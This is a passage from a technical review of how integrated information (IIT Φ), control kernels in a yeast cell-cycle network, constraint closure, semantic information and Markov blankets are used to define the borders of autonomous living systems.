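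Like the chain, every feed-forward network has a Φ of 0, however long or complex it is. This is because its elements can always be ordered so that influence runs only forwards. Wherever that order is split, no connections run backwards across the split, so cutting the backward direction changes nothing.

This result depends on cutting in one direction at a time. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) defends this choice with the example of a part that receives influence from the rest of a system but sends none. A two-way cut would remove the part's inputs, and that loss would make the system look unified even though the part does not affect the rest of it.

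In agents, sensors and motors usually fall outside the border because sensors receive nothing from the rest of the network and motors send nothing back to it. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) examined a simulated agent whose border enclosed only two hidden elements that fed back to each other. A second agent did the same task equally well with a feed-forward network and had no border. The "unfolding argument" against IIT is based on cases like this.

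### What IIT 4.0 changed

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, replaced much of this procedure. The analyst now cuts the candidate set directly, before listing any mechanisms, and the resulting score has a new symbol, φₛ. The earth mover's distance has gone. On the effect side, the loss from a cut is

φₑ = p(s′ | s) log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p_cut(s′ | s) ]

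Here s is the set's present state, and s′ is the single next state that s favours most strongly relative to chance. A matching formula covers causes, and the analysis uses the smaller of the two values.

The factor p(s′ | s) in front of the logarithm penalises uncertainty heavily. *System Integrated Information* gives the example of four deterministic units whose present state carries 4 bits about the next, before any cut. If one unit becomes noisy and reaches its expected state with probability 0.6, the figure for all four drops to 1.95. Adding an unreliable element to a set can therefore lower its score.

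Cuts may now divide a set into more than two parts. To choose among them, the analyst divides each cut's loss by the number of possible connections it severs, since otherwise the search would tend to split off single elements. In the copying pair, cutting one connection loses 1 bit and cutting both loses 2, so the loss per connection is the same. The analyst breaks the tie by choosing the larger loss, so φₛ is 2, whereas the simplified count gave 1.

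The meaning of Φ has also changed. In 2017, Φ measured what was lost when a system was cut, and it determined where the borders lay. In IIT 4.0, φₛ determines the borders, and Φ is the sum of the φ values of the mechanisms inside them and of the overlaps between those mechanisms' causes and effects. A Φ of 0.4 from the older work therefore cannot be compared directly with a Φ of 6,747 from the newer work.

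Borders also no longer nest, because the search selects the set with the highest φₛ, excludes every set that shares an element with it, and repeats on the remaining elements. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues ran this search on eight units. Five formed a ring, two were noisy and strongly connected to each other, and one had a strong connection to itself. The search returned exactly those three sets. The intrinsic information of the ring's units rose with each unit added, but φₛ stayed low until the fifth closed the ring, because until then some cut always avoided the strong connections. Adding a unit from outside the complete ring created a new weak point and lowered φₛ again.

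In that example, the single unit with the self-connection scored highest, at 0.49, compared with 0.12 for the ring. This makes it awkward to read φₛ as a degree of autonomy, because that unit is little more than a noisy version of the stuck switch. The paper's answer is that finding a border depends only on where a maximum occurs, not on its absolute height.

### An agent coupled to its environment

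All these examples are tiny. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, went to the other extreme and worked with infinitely many elements. They used a kinetic Ising model, a model from statistical physics in which each unit is at −1 or +1 and tends towards the state that its inputs favour. One region of units stands for an agent, A, and another for its environment, E. Only the agent's units influence one another directly. With so many units, the average state of each region is enough to describe it. If a is the agent's average now and e the environment's, their values at the next step, a′ and e′, are

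a′ = tanh[(J_AA a + J_AE e) / 2]

e′ = tanh(J_EA a)

J_AA measures how strongly the agent influences itself, J_EA how strongly the agent influences the environment, and J_AE how strongly the environment influences the agent. The product J_AE J_EA is the feedback that reaches the agent through the environment. If this feedback and the agent's direct feedback, J_AA, add up to less than 2, both averages decay to 0. Above 2, the averages sustain each other at nonzero values. The critical point is at 2, where slightly weakening the connections has a very large effect on the long-run state.

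The researchers computed a version of φ for the agent alone and for agent plus environment. Just above the critical point both grow without limit, and the formulas differ in one factor:

φ_A = J_AA K / √(J_AA + J_AE J_EA − 2)

φ_AE = J_AE J_EA K / √(J_AA + J_AE J_EA − 2)

K is the same for the agent and the combined system, so the agent is the more integrated unit if its direct feedback is stronger than its feedback through the environment. The switch comes where both kinds of feedback equal 1. If agent and environment influence each other with a strength of 0.8, the critical point is at J_AA = 1.36, and the agent's φ is about twice that of the combined system. With a strength of 1.2, the critical point is at J_AA = 0.56, and the combined system's φ is about two and a half times the agent's.

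Aguilera and Di Paolo found a similar switch in a second model, in which the agent has separate sensor and motor regions and the environment has its own dynamics. The agent came out ahead over a slightly wider range in this model. They suggest this may reflect a greater asymmetry between agent and environment, meaning the agent's ability to modulate its coupling with its surroundings.

The switch could be a discovery about borders or a counterexample to the method. One reason to treat it as a discovery is that the formulas do not use the labels "agent" and "environment", and a method that always confirmed those labels would be of little use. However, an organism in close contact with its surroundings does not normally stop being a separate organism, which counts against the method.

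The objection loses some of its force because the agent's own feedback varies along with its coupling to the world. At the critical point the two kinds of feedback must add up to 2, so the agent with strong coupling has weak feedback of its own. The model therefore compares an agent that mostly sustains its own activity with one whose activity mostly depends on a loop through its surroundings. It seems reasonable to include the surroundings in the second agent's system, which makes the result a sensible finding about integration. It is still a counterexample to the hope that the most integrated unit will always be what a biologist would call the organism.

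The result also applies to a modified φ. Aguilera and Di Paolo considered only effects, left out the step from φ to Φ, followed the effects of a cut over many time steps, and let the elements outside the group under test keep running normally. They made the last change because treating those elements as noise, as IIT does, shifted the critical point. Had they held the environment fixed, as IIT does with everything outside a candidate set, feedback through it could not have contributed to the agent's score. Φ may not switch in the same place as the modified φ.

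Away from the critical point, φ stays finite however many units the system has, so φ per unit approaches zero as the system grows. The pair infer, more speculatively, that a living system must stay near a critical point as it grows to keep its integration. Their companion paper, *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018), presents a model that does so while its environment changes.

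### The cost of the search

For eight elements, the largest candidate set alone allows 254 one-way cuts into two parts, and each cut means recalculating up to 255 possible mechanisms. IIT 4.0 requires no less computation. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) puts the search for the right partition on the order of n factorial, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty elements. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues accept that a full analysis is possible only for idealised systems of a few units, and that nobody could carry out all the interventions needed to fill in a realistic system's transition table.

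Researchers usually deal with the amount of computation by approximating Φ. Marshall and colleagues did so even for the yeast model, considering only the cuts that isolate the inputs or outputs of a single element, which leaves 16 cuts for the full set of eight elements. Since Φ is a minimum over cuts, checking fewer of them can only overstate it. Aguilera and Di Paolo could avoid the search altogether because all the units in a region were alike and the weakest cut was easy to find, but a cell isn't uniform in this way. The amount of computation required doesn't show that the idea is wrong, but it does mean that almost all the evidence for it comes from very small networks.

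### Dependence on the version

A system's causal borders depend on which formulas one uses. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) noted that IIT 2.0 and IIT 3.0 define the bounded unit differently. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) changes the measure again after IIT 4.0, adding another quantity, intrinsic differentiation, and taking the lowest of several values as a system's score.

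Defenders reply that the revisions are converging. According to Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, the measure of information in IIT 4.0 is the only one that satisfies the theory's postulates, which translate supposedly undeniable properties of experience into physical terms. This reply is of limited use to someone applying the theory's mathematics to yeast, because it doesn't explain why the border of a cell should obey a requirement derived from what experience is like. They also say that the properties singling out their measure have an independent justification, and a biologist would have to rely on that argument instead.

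Sets that fall into unconnected parts score zero in both the 2017 form and IIT 4.0, and so do feed-forward networks of more than one element. The ranking of overlapping sets that all score above zero is much less secure, and that ranking determines the border. In the IIT 4.0 paper, one six-unit network does not count as a single system because a set of four of its units scores slightly higher.

### Whether integration marks a border

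IIT 4.0 selects only one of any group of overlapping sets because the theory holds that an experience is definite, so everything is either part of it or not. According to *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*, the other sets do not "truly exist" except from the perspective of some other conscious being. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues expect the selected set in a human being to lie mainly in the posterior cortex. This may be right about experience, but it would be a strange account of biological autonomy, because the animal that feeds and repairs itself would have no border of its own.

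The 2017 practice of keeping all local maxima suits biology better because it allows one border around part of the brain and another around the whole animal. Krakauer and colleagues similarly allow one individual to contain others. But causal analysis then yields a collection of borders instead of a single border for the system, and the biologist has to decide which of them matters.

Marshall and colleagues propose testing the method by building a detailed model of an entire cell, together with some of its surroundings, and checking whether the analysis includes the right elements. The membrane is the obvious element to check, since biologists normally count it as part of the cell. But they also say that the membrane might turn out to be a helpful background condition rather than part of the causal system. The membrane can therefore test the method only if they decide beforehand which result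 would count against it.

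## Control from inside in a model of the yeast cell cycle

Marshall and colleagues had no model of a whole cell on which to run that test, so they used a published model of the protein network that controls cell division in fission yeast. Davidich and Bornholdt (2008) described this model in *Boolean Network Model Predicts Cell Cycle Sequence of Fission Yeast*. They built it from the known interactions between the proteins, without reaction rates or concentrations, and found that it still went through the right states in the right order.

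In phase G1, the cell grows and commits to dividing. It copies its DNA in S, grows further in G2, and separates its chromosomes and splits in M. The main driver of this cycle is a protein complex, which the model represents by two variables, Cdc2/13 for moderate activity and Cdc2/13* for high activity. Ste9, Rum1 and Slp1 inhibit the complex. Wee1 keeps it from reaching high activity, and Cdc25 removes that block. The enzyme PP helps return the network to rest, and SK stands for a group of enzymes that start division.

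In the update rule described earlier, each activating input counts as +1 and each inhibiting input as −1. The threshold is 0 for every protein except two. It is −0.5 for Cdc2/13, which therefore appears whenever none of its inhibitors is present, and 0.5 for Cdc2/13*, which needs more activation than inhibition. Once SK is on, the rule produces this sequence:

| State | Proteins present | Phase |
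|---|---|---|
| t₁ | SK, Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 | G1 |
| t₂ | Wee1 | G1/S |
| t₃ | Cdc2/13, Wee1 | G2 |
| t₄ | Cdc2/13, Cdc25 | G2 |
| t₅ | Cdc2/13, Cdc2/13*, Cdc25 | G2/M |
| t₆ | Cdc2/13, Cdc2/13*, Cdc25, Slp1 | G2/M |
| t₇ | Slp1, Cdc25, PP | M |
| t₈ | Ste9, Rum1, Wee1, PP | M |
| t₉ | Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 | G1 |

The network then stays in t₉, its resting state, until something outside it switches SK on again.

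Each of the network's 512 joint states leads to one of 13 attractors: 12 fixed points and one repeating cycle. The resting state has the largest basin, meaning the set of states that lead to it, with 378 of the 512. This makes the network robust, because it will probably still return to rest after a disturbance. Davidich and Bornholdt, whose version has a tenth variable for cell size, found that 73% of states led to rest. In random networks with the same numbers of each kind of link, the largest basin averaged about 40% of states.

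### Control from outside

An experimenter can enlarge the basin by "pinning" a protein, or holding it at its resting value regardless of its inputs. A control kernel is the smallest set of proteins that, when pinned, makes every state lead to a chosen attractor. Kim, Park and Cho (2013) found in *Discovery of a kernel for controlling biomolecular regulatory networks* that such sets make up only a small fraction of the networks they control. The yeast model's kernel consists of Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 and Cdc25. Pinning the first three as present and Cdc25 as absent expands the basin from 378 states to all 512.

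The update rule explains why control requires these four proteins. When Cdc2/13, Cdc2/13*, PP and SK are all absent, nothing acts on the four control proteins, so each keeps its state, like the holder in the earlier example. The 12 fixed points differ only in which of the four are present. For example, the resting state with Cdc25 added is a fixed point, and it remains one unless the experimenter pins Cdc25. The same argument applies to the other three proteins. *The basis of easy controllability in Boolean networks* notes that an attractor can have several kernels of the same size, but the yeast resting state has only this one.

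Marshall and colleagues also pinned the proteins one at a time. Pinning Cdc2/13, Ste9 or Rum1 enlarged the basin, pinning SK made no difference, and pinning any of the other five reduced it. Those five include Wee1 and Cdc25, even though both are needed in the kernel. If only Wee1 is pinned, its inhibition of Cdc2/13* cancels the activation from Cdc25, and the network can get stuck before mitosis.

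### Control from inside

Pinning shows how an outsider can control the network, but not what controls it when nobody interferes. To find out, Marshall and colleagues calculated φ for every group of proteins in the resting state. They left out SK, which receives no input from the other eight.

Of the 255 possible groups of proteins, 49 were irreducible mechanisms. These were all eight single proteins, with an average φ of 0.21, and 41 larger groups, with an average of 0.05. The control kernel was not among them. Its four proteins give an outsider complete control, but their φ as a set is 0, so they do not act as a unit within the network.

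However, the mechanisms act on the control proteins more often than on the other four. Of the 49 mechanisms, 42 constrain the next state of at least one control protein, while 30 constrain the next state of at least one of the other four (p = 0.029 in a permutation test). There was no such difference in which proteins make up the mechanisms, since 42 contain a control protein and 45 contain one of the others.

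Some of this asymmetry is already visible in the wiring. PP pushes all four control proteins towards their resting values, while Cdc2/13 pushes them away. Among the remaining proteins, Slp1 takes on the previous state of Cdc2/13*, and PP takes on the previous state of Slp1. The causal analysis adds the joint effects. For example, Cdc2/13 and PP form a mechanism with a φ of 0.15 that constrains the next states of Ste9 and Rum1.

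The most interesting mechanism consists of Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1, the three proteins that enlarge the basin when pinned alone. Their joint φ is also 0.15, and together they constrain exactly the four proteins of the control kernel in the next state. If the trio is in its resting state, with Cdc2/13 absent and the other two present, and the rest of the network is random, each control kernel protein has a 3/4 probability of taking its resting value. All four do so with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 0.32, which makes this the most likely of the 16 combinations. If the trio is random too, the probability is about 0.02.

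Marshall and colleagues call this self-regulation, because a mechanism inside the network pushes the kernel to the state in which an experimenter would have pinned it. The finding is narrower than that term suggests, since Ste9 and Rum1 belong to both the trio and the kernel, and part of the effect is that they keep their own present states. The direction of the push also depends on the trio's state. At t₄, when Cdc2/13 is present and the other two are absent, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.56 that Cdc25 will be the only control protein present, the reverse of the resting pattern. The trio therefore doesn't always steer the network back to rest, which is useful because a cell has to leave its resting state to divide.

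### The borders through the cycle

Marshall and colleagues then calculated Φ for every candidate set in the resting state. Five sets had a Φ above 0, and three of those were local maxima:

| Set | Φ |
|---|---|
| All eight proteins | 0.431 |
| Cdc2/13, Ste9, Rum1 | 0.090 |
| Cdc2/13, Ste9, Rum1, Cdc2/13*, Wee1, Cdc25 | 0.001 |

The eight-protein set was a local maximum in all eight analysable states of the sequence, although the number of mechanisms with more than one protein ranged from 10 at t₁ to 111 at t₄. State t₂ could not be analysed because, with SK absent, no earlier state of the eight proteins leads to it, so its causes within the set are undefined. The analysis therefore leaves out the step at which SK sets off the division from outside the set.

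The border can move in states outside the normal sequence. When SK is the only protein present, the single local maximum contains six proteins and excludes Rum1 and Wee1. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence that the stable border comes from what the mechanisms do in particular states, not from the wiring alone.

In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, three of the same researchers (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) tested whether the border remains under a coarser description. They grouped the eight proteins into "black boxes", each of which affects the others only through designated output proteins, and let two, three or four time steps count as one. Of the 124,176 resulting systems, only about 0.22% had a Φ above 0 in any given state. Five local maxima of Φ lasted through the whole sequence. One was the original eight-protein description, and the other four grouped the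 same proteins into two or three larger units. Slp1 was an output in all four of these, which the researchers took as a sign that it helps hold the network together over longer periods. The outer border therefore remained, but the analysis did not identify one level of description as the right one.

### The same sequence from a simpler network

Guanyu Wang and colleagues showed in 2010 that the network can lose many of its connections and still produce the nine states exactly. The smallest set of connections that does so is its backbone. Marshall and colleagues found that the backbone as a whole has a Φ of 0. A six-protein part of it is a local maximum in only three of the eight states, and this part has no mechanisms larger than a single protein. They concluded that the full network is causally autonomous and the backbone is not, although both perform the same function.

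The whole backbone has a Φ of 0 because Rum1 and Wee1 have no outgoing connections in it. A cut can therefore separate them from the rest without losing anything, as it could with the element that only copied the pair in the earlier example.

The comparison is also weak evidence that integration is what lets a cell maintain itself. Marshall and colleagues say that the backbone can't maintain itself when conditions change, and the evidence for this is the size of its basin. The connections missing from the backbone are the ones that make the full network robust, so removing them reduces both robustness and integration. Separating the two would require networks that produce the same sequence and have equally large basins but differ in Φ.

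### How firm the numbers are

In *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, Hanson and Walker (2023) recalculated Φ for the trio and found 244 possible values, from 0.00 to 0.83. If Φ is 0, the trio has no border. The values differ because several purviews can tie for a mechanism's highest φ while giving different probabilities, and Φ depends on which one the analyst picks. Hanson and Sara Walker, also an author of the 2017 study, followed every tied option. They expect similar results for the other two sets, which were too large to recalculate.

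Oizumi and colleagues had proposed choosing the largest of the tied purviews, and the software used for the yeast study follows that rule, so the published 0.090 isn't quite a random pick from the 244. Hanson and Walker found that the rule gave a single positive value for every small system they tested, including the trio, but they constructed a system of three majority gates for which it fails to do so. They object that the rule doesn't follow from the theory's postulates. Even a biologist who doesn't care about the postulates would need a reason to prefer the largest purview when another choice could make the border disappear. IIT 4.0 finds borders before it lists any mechanisms, so these ties would no longer affect them, but the yeast values come from the older procedure.

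The approximation described earlier is a separate problem that affects the larger sets. Any division of three elements into two parts isolates one of them, so the approximation checks every cut of the trio and does not change its value. For the six-protein set it checks only 12 of 62 cuts, so the true value could be below 0.001, or even 0.

The shortcut is probably less of a concern for the full network. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, tested it on 2,032 random networks of three to six elements with a similar threshold rule. The approximate and exact values were almost perfectly correlated, and the approximate values were about 2% too high on average. None of those networks had eight elements, but a 2% error would hardly change 0.431.

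Their results also suggest a comparison with random networks, which the yeast study lacks. The random six-element networks had an average Φ of 0.386, with a standard deviation of 0.487, and the average rose with network size. A Φ of 0.431 for eight elements is therefore not unusual, even for a network with no biological function. The stability of the border is more promising, but judging whether it is unusual would require measuring how often random networks keep a border around all their elements through a comparable sequence of states.

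### From the network to the cell

Even a secure border in this model would enclose variables that correspond only loosely to parts of a cell. Cdc2/13 and Cdc2/13*, for example, are the same complex at two levels of activity, and Davidich and Bornholdt list PP as an unknown phosphatase. A better model might treat the complex as one element with three levels, and *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* extends the calculation to such elements.

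SK is outside the border because the model gives it no input from the other eight proteins. But SK includes the complex of Cdc2 with the protein Cig2, and this complex drives one of the cycle's two main checkpoints, according to the 2025 preprint *Network topology creates independent control of G2-M from G1-S checkpoints*. If the real network feeds back on that complex, a fuller model could place SK inside the border. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only a small functional part of the cell and lacks a membrane. They also acknowledge that the eight proteins might not keep their border in a model that includes more of the cell.

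Marshall and colleagues describe an autonomous system as one that defines and maintains its own borders. In the model, the border persists in the sense that Φ keeps its local maximum as the state changes. The model's proteins do not make or repair one another, and the wiring is fixed from the start. A living cell must do work to stay in existence, and the model does not represent that work.

Marshall and colleagues make one prediction about real yeast, that knocking out the genes for Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1 together would have an effect "greater than the sum of its parts". They did not test this, and the experiment would be hard to interpret. Removing Cdc2/13 would also eliminate Cdc2/13*, so the experiment would not isolate the three proteins. They also inhibit one another's activity, so the ordinary Boolean model might already predict a combined effect that differs from the sum of the separate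 ones. The experiment would support the causal analysis only if it confirmed something that simulating the knockouts did not predict.

Other researchers have since calculated Φ for a model of a virus and its host and for a network that regulates the tumour-suppressing protein p53. Hanson and Walker found ties in those calculations too, but none of the alternative values of Φ was 0, so the conclusion that those networks are integrated is safer than it is for the yeast trio.

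### A possible use in research on the origin of life

Marshall and colleagues hope the method will help identify when a chemical system becomes alive. A set of molecules that promote one another's production, or a simple protocell, might carry out a lifelike function without being integrated. Marshall's group would not count such a system as autonomous. Because the search for borders doesn't assume a membrane or any particular chemistry, researchers could in principle apply it to systems unlike any known organism.

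A Φ above 0 would be far too weak a criterion, since two elements that copy each other meet it. A stable border is a stricter criterion, but the yeast study doesn't specify how stable it must be or over what range of conditions. Researchers would also have to intervene on the chemicals to get the transition probabilities.

*Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives* (Kim, Valentini and colleagues, 2021) questions whether there is a sharp transition between non-living and living systems. The paper, which shares two authors with the earlier study, including Walker, suggests that systems lie on a spectrum from less to more alive. It recommends applying several measures of information and causation, because each captures only part of a system's structure. On this view, a causal border would be one piece of evidence about where a system lies on the spectrum, and its first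 appearance need not coincide with the beginning of life.

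## Borders that a system makes and maintains

The yeast network has a causal border, but nothing in the model builds its proteins, repairs them or keeps them together. Many theorists of biology think such a border leaves out the most important fact about a living thing, which is that it produces the boundary between itself and its surroundings. In their view, an autonomous system has to keep producing this boundary, because it would otherwise fall apart.

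### A membrane and the metabolism inside it

Maturana and Varela called a system autopoietic if it makes its own components and those components continue the production and form the system's boundary in space. The standard example is the cell. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) quotes a later account by Varela and colleagues, in which a cell stands out from a "molecular soup" because its metabolism determines its boundary. If production stops, the components gradually diffuse back into the soup. A cell normally takes in simpler molecules and assembles them into working parts, so it doesn't have to make everything from scratch (Farnsworth, 2018, *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*).

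Varela later widened the idea of autopoiesis into organisational closure, which requires only a network of processes that depend on one another and together form a recognisable unit. Autopoiesis is the special case in which the processes are biochemical and have a boundary in space. Guénin--Carlut (2026), in *A Tale of Two Principles*, reports the criticism that organisational closure does not clearly separate a living thing from a candle flame or the water cycle, which also keep themselves going.

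Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Maël Montévil proposed closure of constraints as a stricter condition. They distinguish processes, such as chemical reactions and flows, from constraints, which alter a process but stay unchanged while it happens. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* gives the example of an enzyme, which speeds up a reaction and is left intact. The same thing can be a constraint over a short period and a product over a longer one. Blood vessels, for example, direct the flow of blood over seconds, but the body rebuilds them over days and months.

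If constraint X acts on a process that produces constraint Y, then Y depends on X. A set of constraints is closed when each one depends on another in the set and also helps to produce another in the set.

A much simplified cell needs only two constraints to meet this condition, a membrane and an enzyme that makes membrane lipids:

- The membrane keeps molecules from drifting away. The cell can then concentrate the ingredients it needs to make more of the enzyme, so the enzyme depends on the membrane.
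- The enzyme speeds up the reaction that makes new lipids. These replace the lipids the membrane loses, so the membrane depends on the enzyme.

The membrane and the enzyme each stay the same during the process they constrain, but both wear out over a longer period. Without the enzyme, the membrane eventually fails, and without the membrane, the enzyme's ingredients disperse. In a real cell, the membrane's effect on the enzyme is indirect and involves genes, ribosomes and much else. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* similarly describes an amoeba's outer membrane as a long-lived constraint on exchanges with the environment that the amoeba's molecules continually rebuild.

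The two elements that copied each other in earlier examples also formed a loop, but they affected only each other's states, whereas each constraint in the cell affects whether the other exists. A transition table with a fixed list of variables can't easily represent this, because a variable stays in the table even after the thing it represents dissolves.

Rebuilding also takes work. The closure covers only the constraints. Matter and energy keep flowing through the cell, and the constraints channel some of that energy into repairing themselves.

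Taken literally, the definition is too broad. Two cells on opposite sides of a pond together form a set in which every constraint depends on another and helps to produce another. Drawing the border around one cell requires a further rule, for example that the set cannot be divided into two closed sets.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Closure of constraints is a yes-or-no condition, and it doesn't measure how much a system relies on knowing about its surroundings. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed a measure of exactly this. They define semantic information as the information about the environment that a system needs, causally, in order to keep existing. The test has four steps:

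1. Choose a system S, an environment E, a time span τ and a starting distribution p(s₀, e₀), which includes any correlations between the two.
2. Run the dynamics until time τ and measure the system's viability, V = −H(S_τ). Low entropy counts as high viability, because a living thing can be in only a tiny fraction of the states its matter could take.
3. Go back to the start and scramble the correlations by replacing p(s₀, e₀) with p(s₀)p(e₀). Run the same dynamics again.
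4. Subtract the second viability from the first.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the test with rocks, hurricanes and birds, and only the bird's information has a high value for its survival. Moving rocks between fields hardly affects how many crumble within a year. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air is in much the same condition an hour later. But a bird that has hidden food and remembers where is more likely to die if moved to a random forest.

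Scrambling makes this a causal test because it changes only the match between system and environment. The birds' memories, the food in the forests and the laws of motion all stay the same. If fewer birds survive, the lost match must be the cause. Comparing well-informed birds with badly informed ones would not show this, because the well-informed birds might also be healthier.

The full scramble doesn't show which information mattered. Suppose food is in one of two places with equal probability, and the system knows which. It also has 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. To put a number on viability, suppose a fed system always ends in one particular state, while a starved one is equally likely to end in any of 1,024 others. With the information intact, every system eats and the final entropy is 0. After a full scramble, half of them starve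 and the entropy is 6 bits. Scrambling only the 1,000 useless bits leaves the entropy at 0. The system therefore has 1,001 bits of information but only 1 bit of semantic information, and losing that bit lowers viability by 6 bits.

To find the useful part in general, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use partial scrambles. A function g groups the environment's states, and the system loses the ability to distinguish states within a group:

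p̂(s₀ | e₀) = p(s₀ | g(e₀))

They then look for the grouping that leaves viability unchanged while preserving the least information. Whatever information remains is semantic.

They tried this on a simulated agent in a row of five locations. The agent starts in the middle with the food's location stored, and eats the food on coming within one step of it. Its initial information is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The three central locations are within reach from the start, so the agent doesn't need to distinguish them. Merging them leaves groups with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which gives about 1.37 bits of semantic information. Scrambling all of the initial information lowered viability by about 22.1 bits after five steps.

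A second version of the measure deals with information that the system acquires over time, as a bacterium does when it senses sugar. This version scrambles transfer entropy, which is the information flow J defined earlier, and divides J into a part that affects the system's persistence and a part that doesn't.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also compare the value of information with the energy needed to acquire it. At room temperature, acquiring one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. If the bit gives the location of a hamburger containing a million joules, a system that has to guess gets half a million fewer joules on average. They don't claim that any real organism uses only this minimum, and their calculation leaves out the energy of the interaction between system and environment.

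Kolchinsky and Wolpert conjecture that the more semantic information a physical system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent. If so, a researcher could look for agents by trying different borders and time spans and keeping those that maximise a measure of semantic information, instead of searching for maxima of Φ. They left both the search and the choice of measure to future work.

The amount of semantic information counts every bit that affects viability, whether it helps or harms. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it could therefore have a large amount of semantic information, even though that information has a negative value because the bacterium would do better without it.

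Kolchinsky and Wolpert stress that the scientist also chooses the viability function. Negative entropy applies to any physical system, but it measures predictability rather than life. A population of cells that always froze into the same dead state would have low entropy and so high viability. Defining viability as the probability of being alive would avoid this problem, but someone would first have to specify which arrangements of atoms make up a living cell.

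### Markov blankets

Another proposal locates the border with statistics alone. A Markov blanket is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes everything inside it independent of everything outside:

I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0

In a network without loops, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, gave the idea a much larger role by arguing that life is an inevitable property of any ergodic random system with a Markov blanket. A system is ergodic if the share of time it spends in each state equals the probability of finding it there. According to Friston, the states inside the blanket will appear to minimise free energy. Free energy is the sum of how improbable the system's condition is for a system of its kind and how far its implicit estimate of the outside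 is from the best available inference. A system that keeps free energy low will seem to model its world and act to preserve itself.

Kirchhoff and colleagues applied the Markov blanket to autonomy. They divide the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. They hold that every living system has one and that a cell ceases to exist if its blanket breaks down. Blankets can also contain smaller blankets, from organelles up to whole organisms, and the largest may extend beyond the skin to parts of the local environment.

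Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that an autonomous system needs more than a Markov blanket. When two pendulums hang from the same movable beam, their motions are independent given the motion of the beam, so the beam is a Markov blanket between them. Each pendulum can then count as "inferring" the other, which they call mere active inference. An autonomous system must also be capable of adaptive active inference, which means choosing among actions by inferring their future consequences. For example, an animal that can't swim can infer the danger of a river and keep away from the bank without ever having fallen in.

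The pendulums show a basic limit of using the blanket as a test. Conditional independence is symmetrical, so what is inside for one pendulum is outside for the other, and nothing in the equation identifies either as the system. In this account, the ability to anticipate distinguishes autonomous systems from the rest, and an analyst would need another way to detect it.

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object to an earlier step, which is inferring a boundary in the world from a blanket in a model. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for statistical inference, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries. They argue that Pearl blankets have empirical support but justify few philosophical conclusions, and that Friston blankets can justify more only with strong extra assumptions. In a medical model, for instance,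 the blanket of a lung disease might consist of smoking, a cough and the other causes of coughing. This blanket is useful for diagnosis, but its members don't form a physical boundary around the disease.

*The empire strikes back* replied in 2021 that there is only one kind of blanket, which appears in two mathematical contexts, static inference and random dynamics. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that the distinction is helpful but resist drawing a sharp line between the two readings. The reply may be right about the mathematics, but it doesn't supply the missing step, because the same mathematical object can describe a cell membrane in one model and a set of symptoms in another.

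A physical interface can also fail to be a statistical blanket. Suppose B tosses a fair coin at every step, and A and C, which are connected only through B, each copy B's previous toss. A and C then always match, but B already shows a new toss. B's present state doesn't account for their agreement, so I(A;C | B) is 1 bit and B is not a blanket. Adding B's previous state would restore independence, but the blanket would then include a past state as well as a physical location. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) raises a similar doubt about the assumption that sparse connections produce a blanket, because that assumption comes from models without the loops that are common in living systems.

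Researchers have since built tools that search data for Markov blankets. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines an object by the flow of information across its blanket. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) extends this approach to product design. It notes that its derivations use only the statistical definition and the algorithm, so the physical interpretation is a separate assumption. The paper also treats the blankets of a cup and of its user as different kinds of boundary. Since both have blankets, something else must explain the difference.

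### Outside causes as signals

Farnsworth starts by asking in what sense an organism causes its own behaviour if every event in it follows from earlier physical events, many of them outside it. Random molecular noise does not resolve this, because an action caused by noise would not be the organism's own either.

His answer depends on how outside events affect an organism's interior. The organism's outer covering limits their direct physical effects, and its receptors convert some events into signals, whose effects depend on the internal network that receives them. Warming affects a bacterium in both ways. It speeds up chemical reactions directly, whatever the bacterium's organisation. But *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes how *E. coli* also responds to a rise in temperature by suppressing its genes for respiration, in anticipation of a loss of oxygen. Heat itself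 doesn't require that response, and bacteria can evolve to weaken it when warmth no longer goes with low oxygen.

Farnsworth requires an autonomous system to have both organisational closure and an internal objective that serves as its goal, and he thinks only organisms have so far shown both. Converting causes into signals can't be sufficient, since a doorbell does that too. He traces an increase in causal independence through five stages, from simple self-regulation to a memory that supports a model of the self, and counts the nested control loops at each stage. He suggests that integrated information might measure this independence.

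Signals are still causes, however. If the environment's history fixed both the bacterium's network and the signals it receives, A would be 0 for a long enough history, however many receptors the bacterium had. Farnsworth's account explains how an organism can come to contribute to its response, but it doesn't show that this contribution is independent of the past.

### A flame, a virus and a robot

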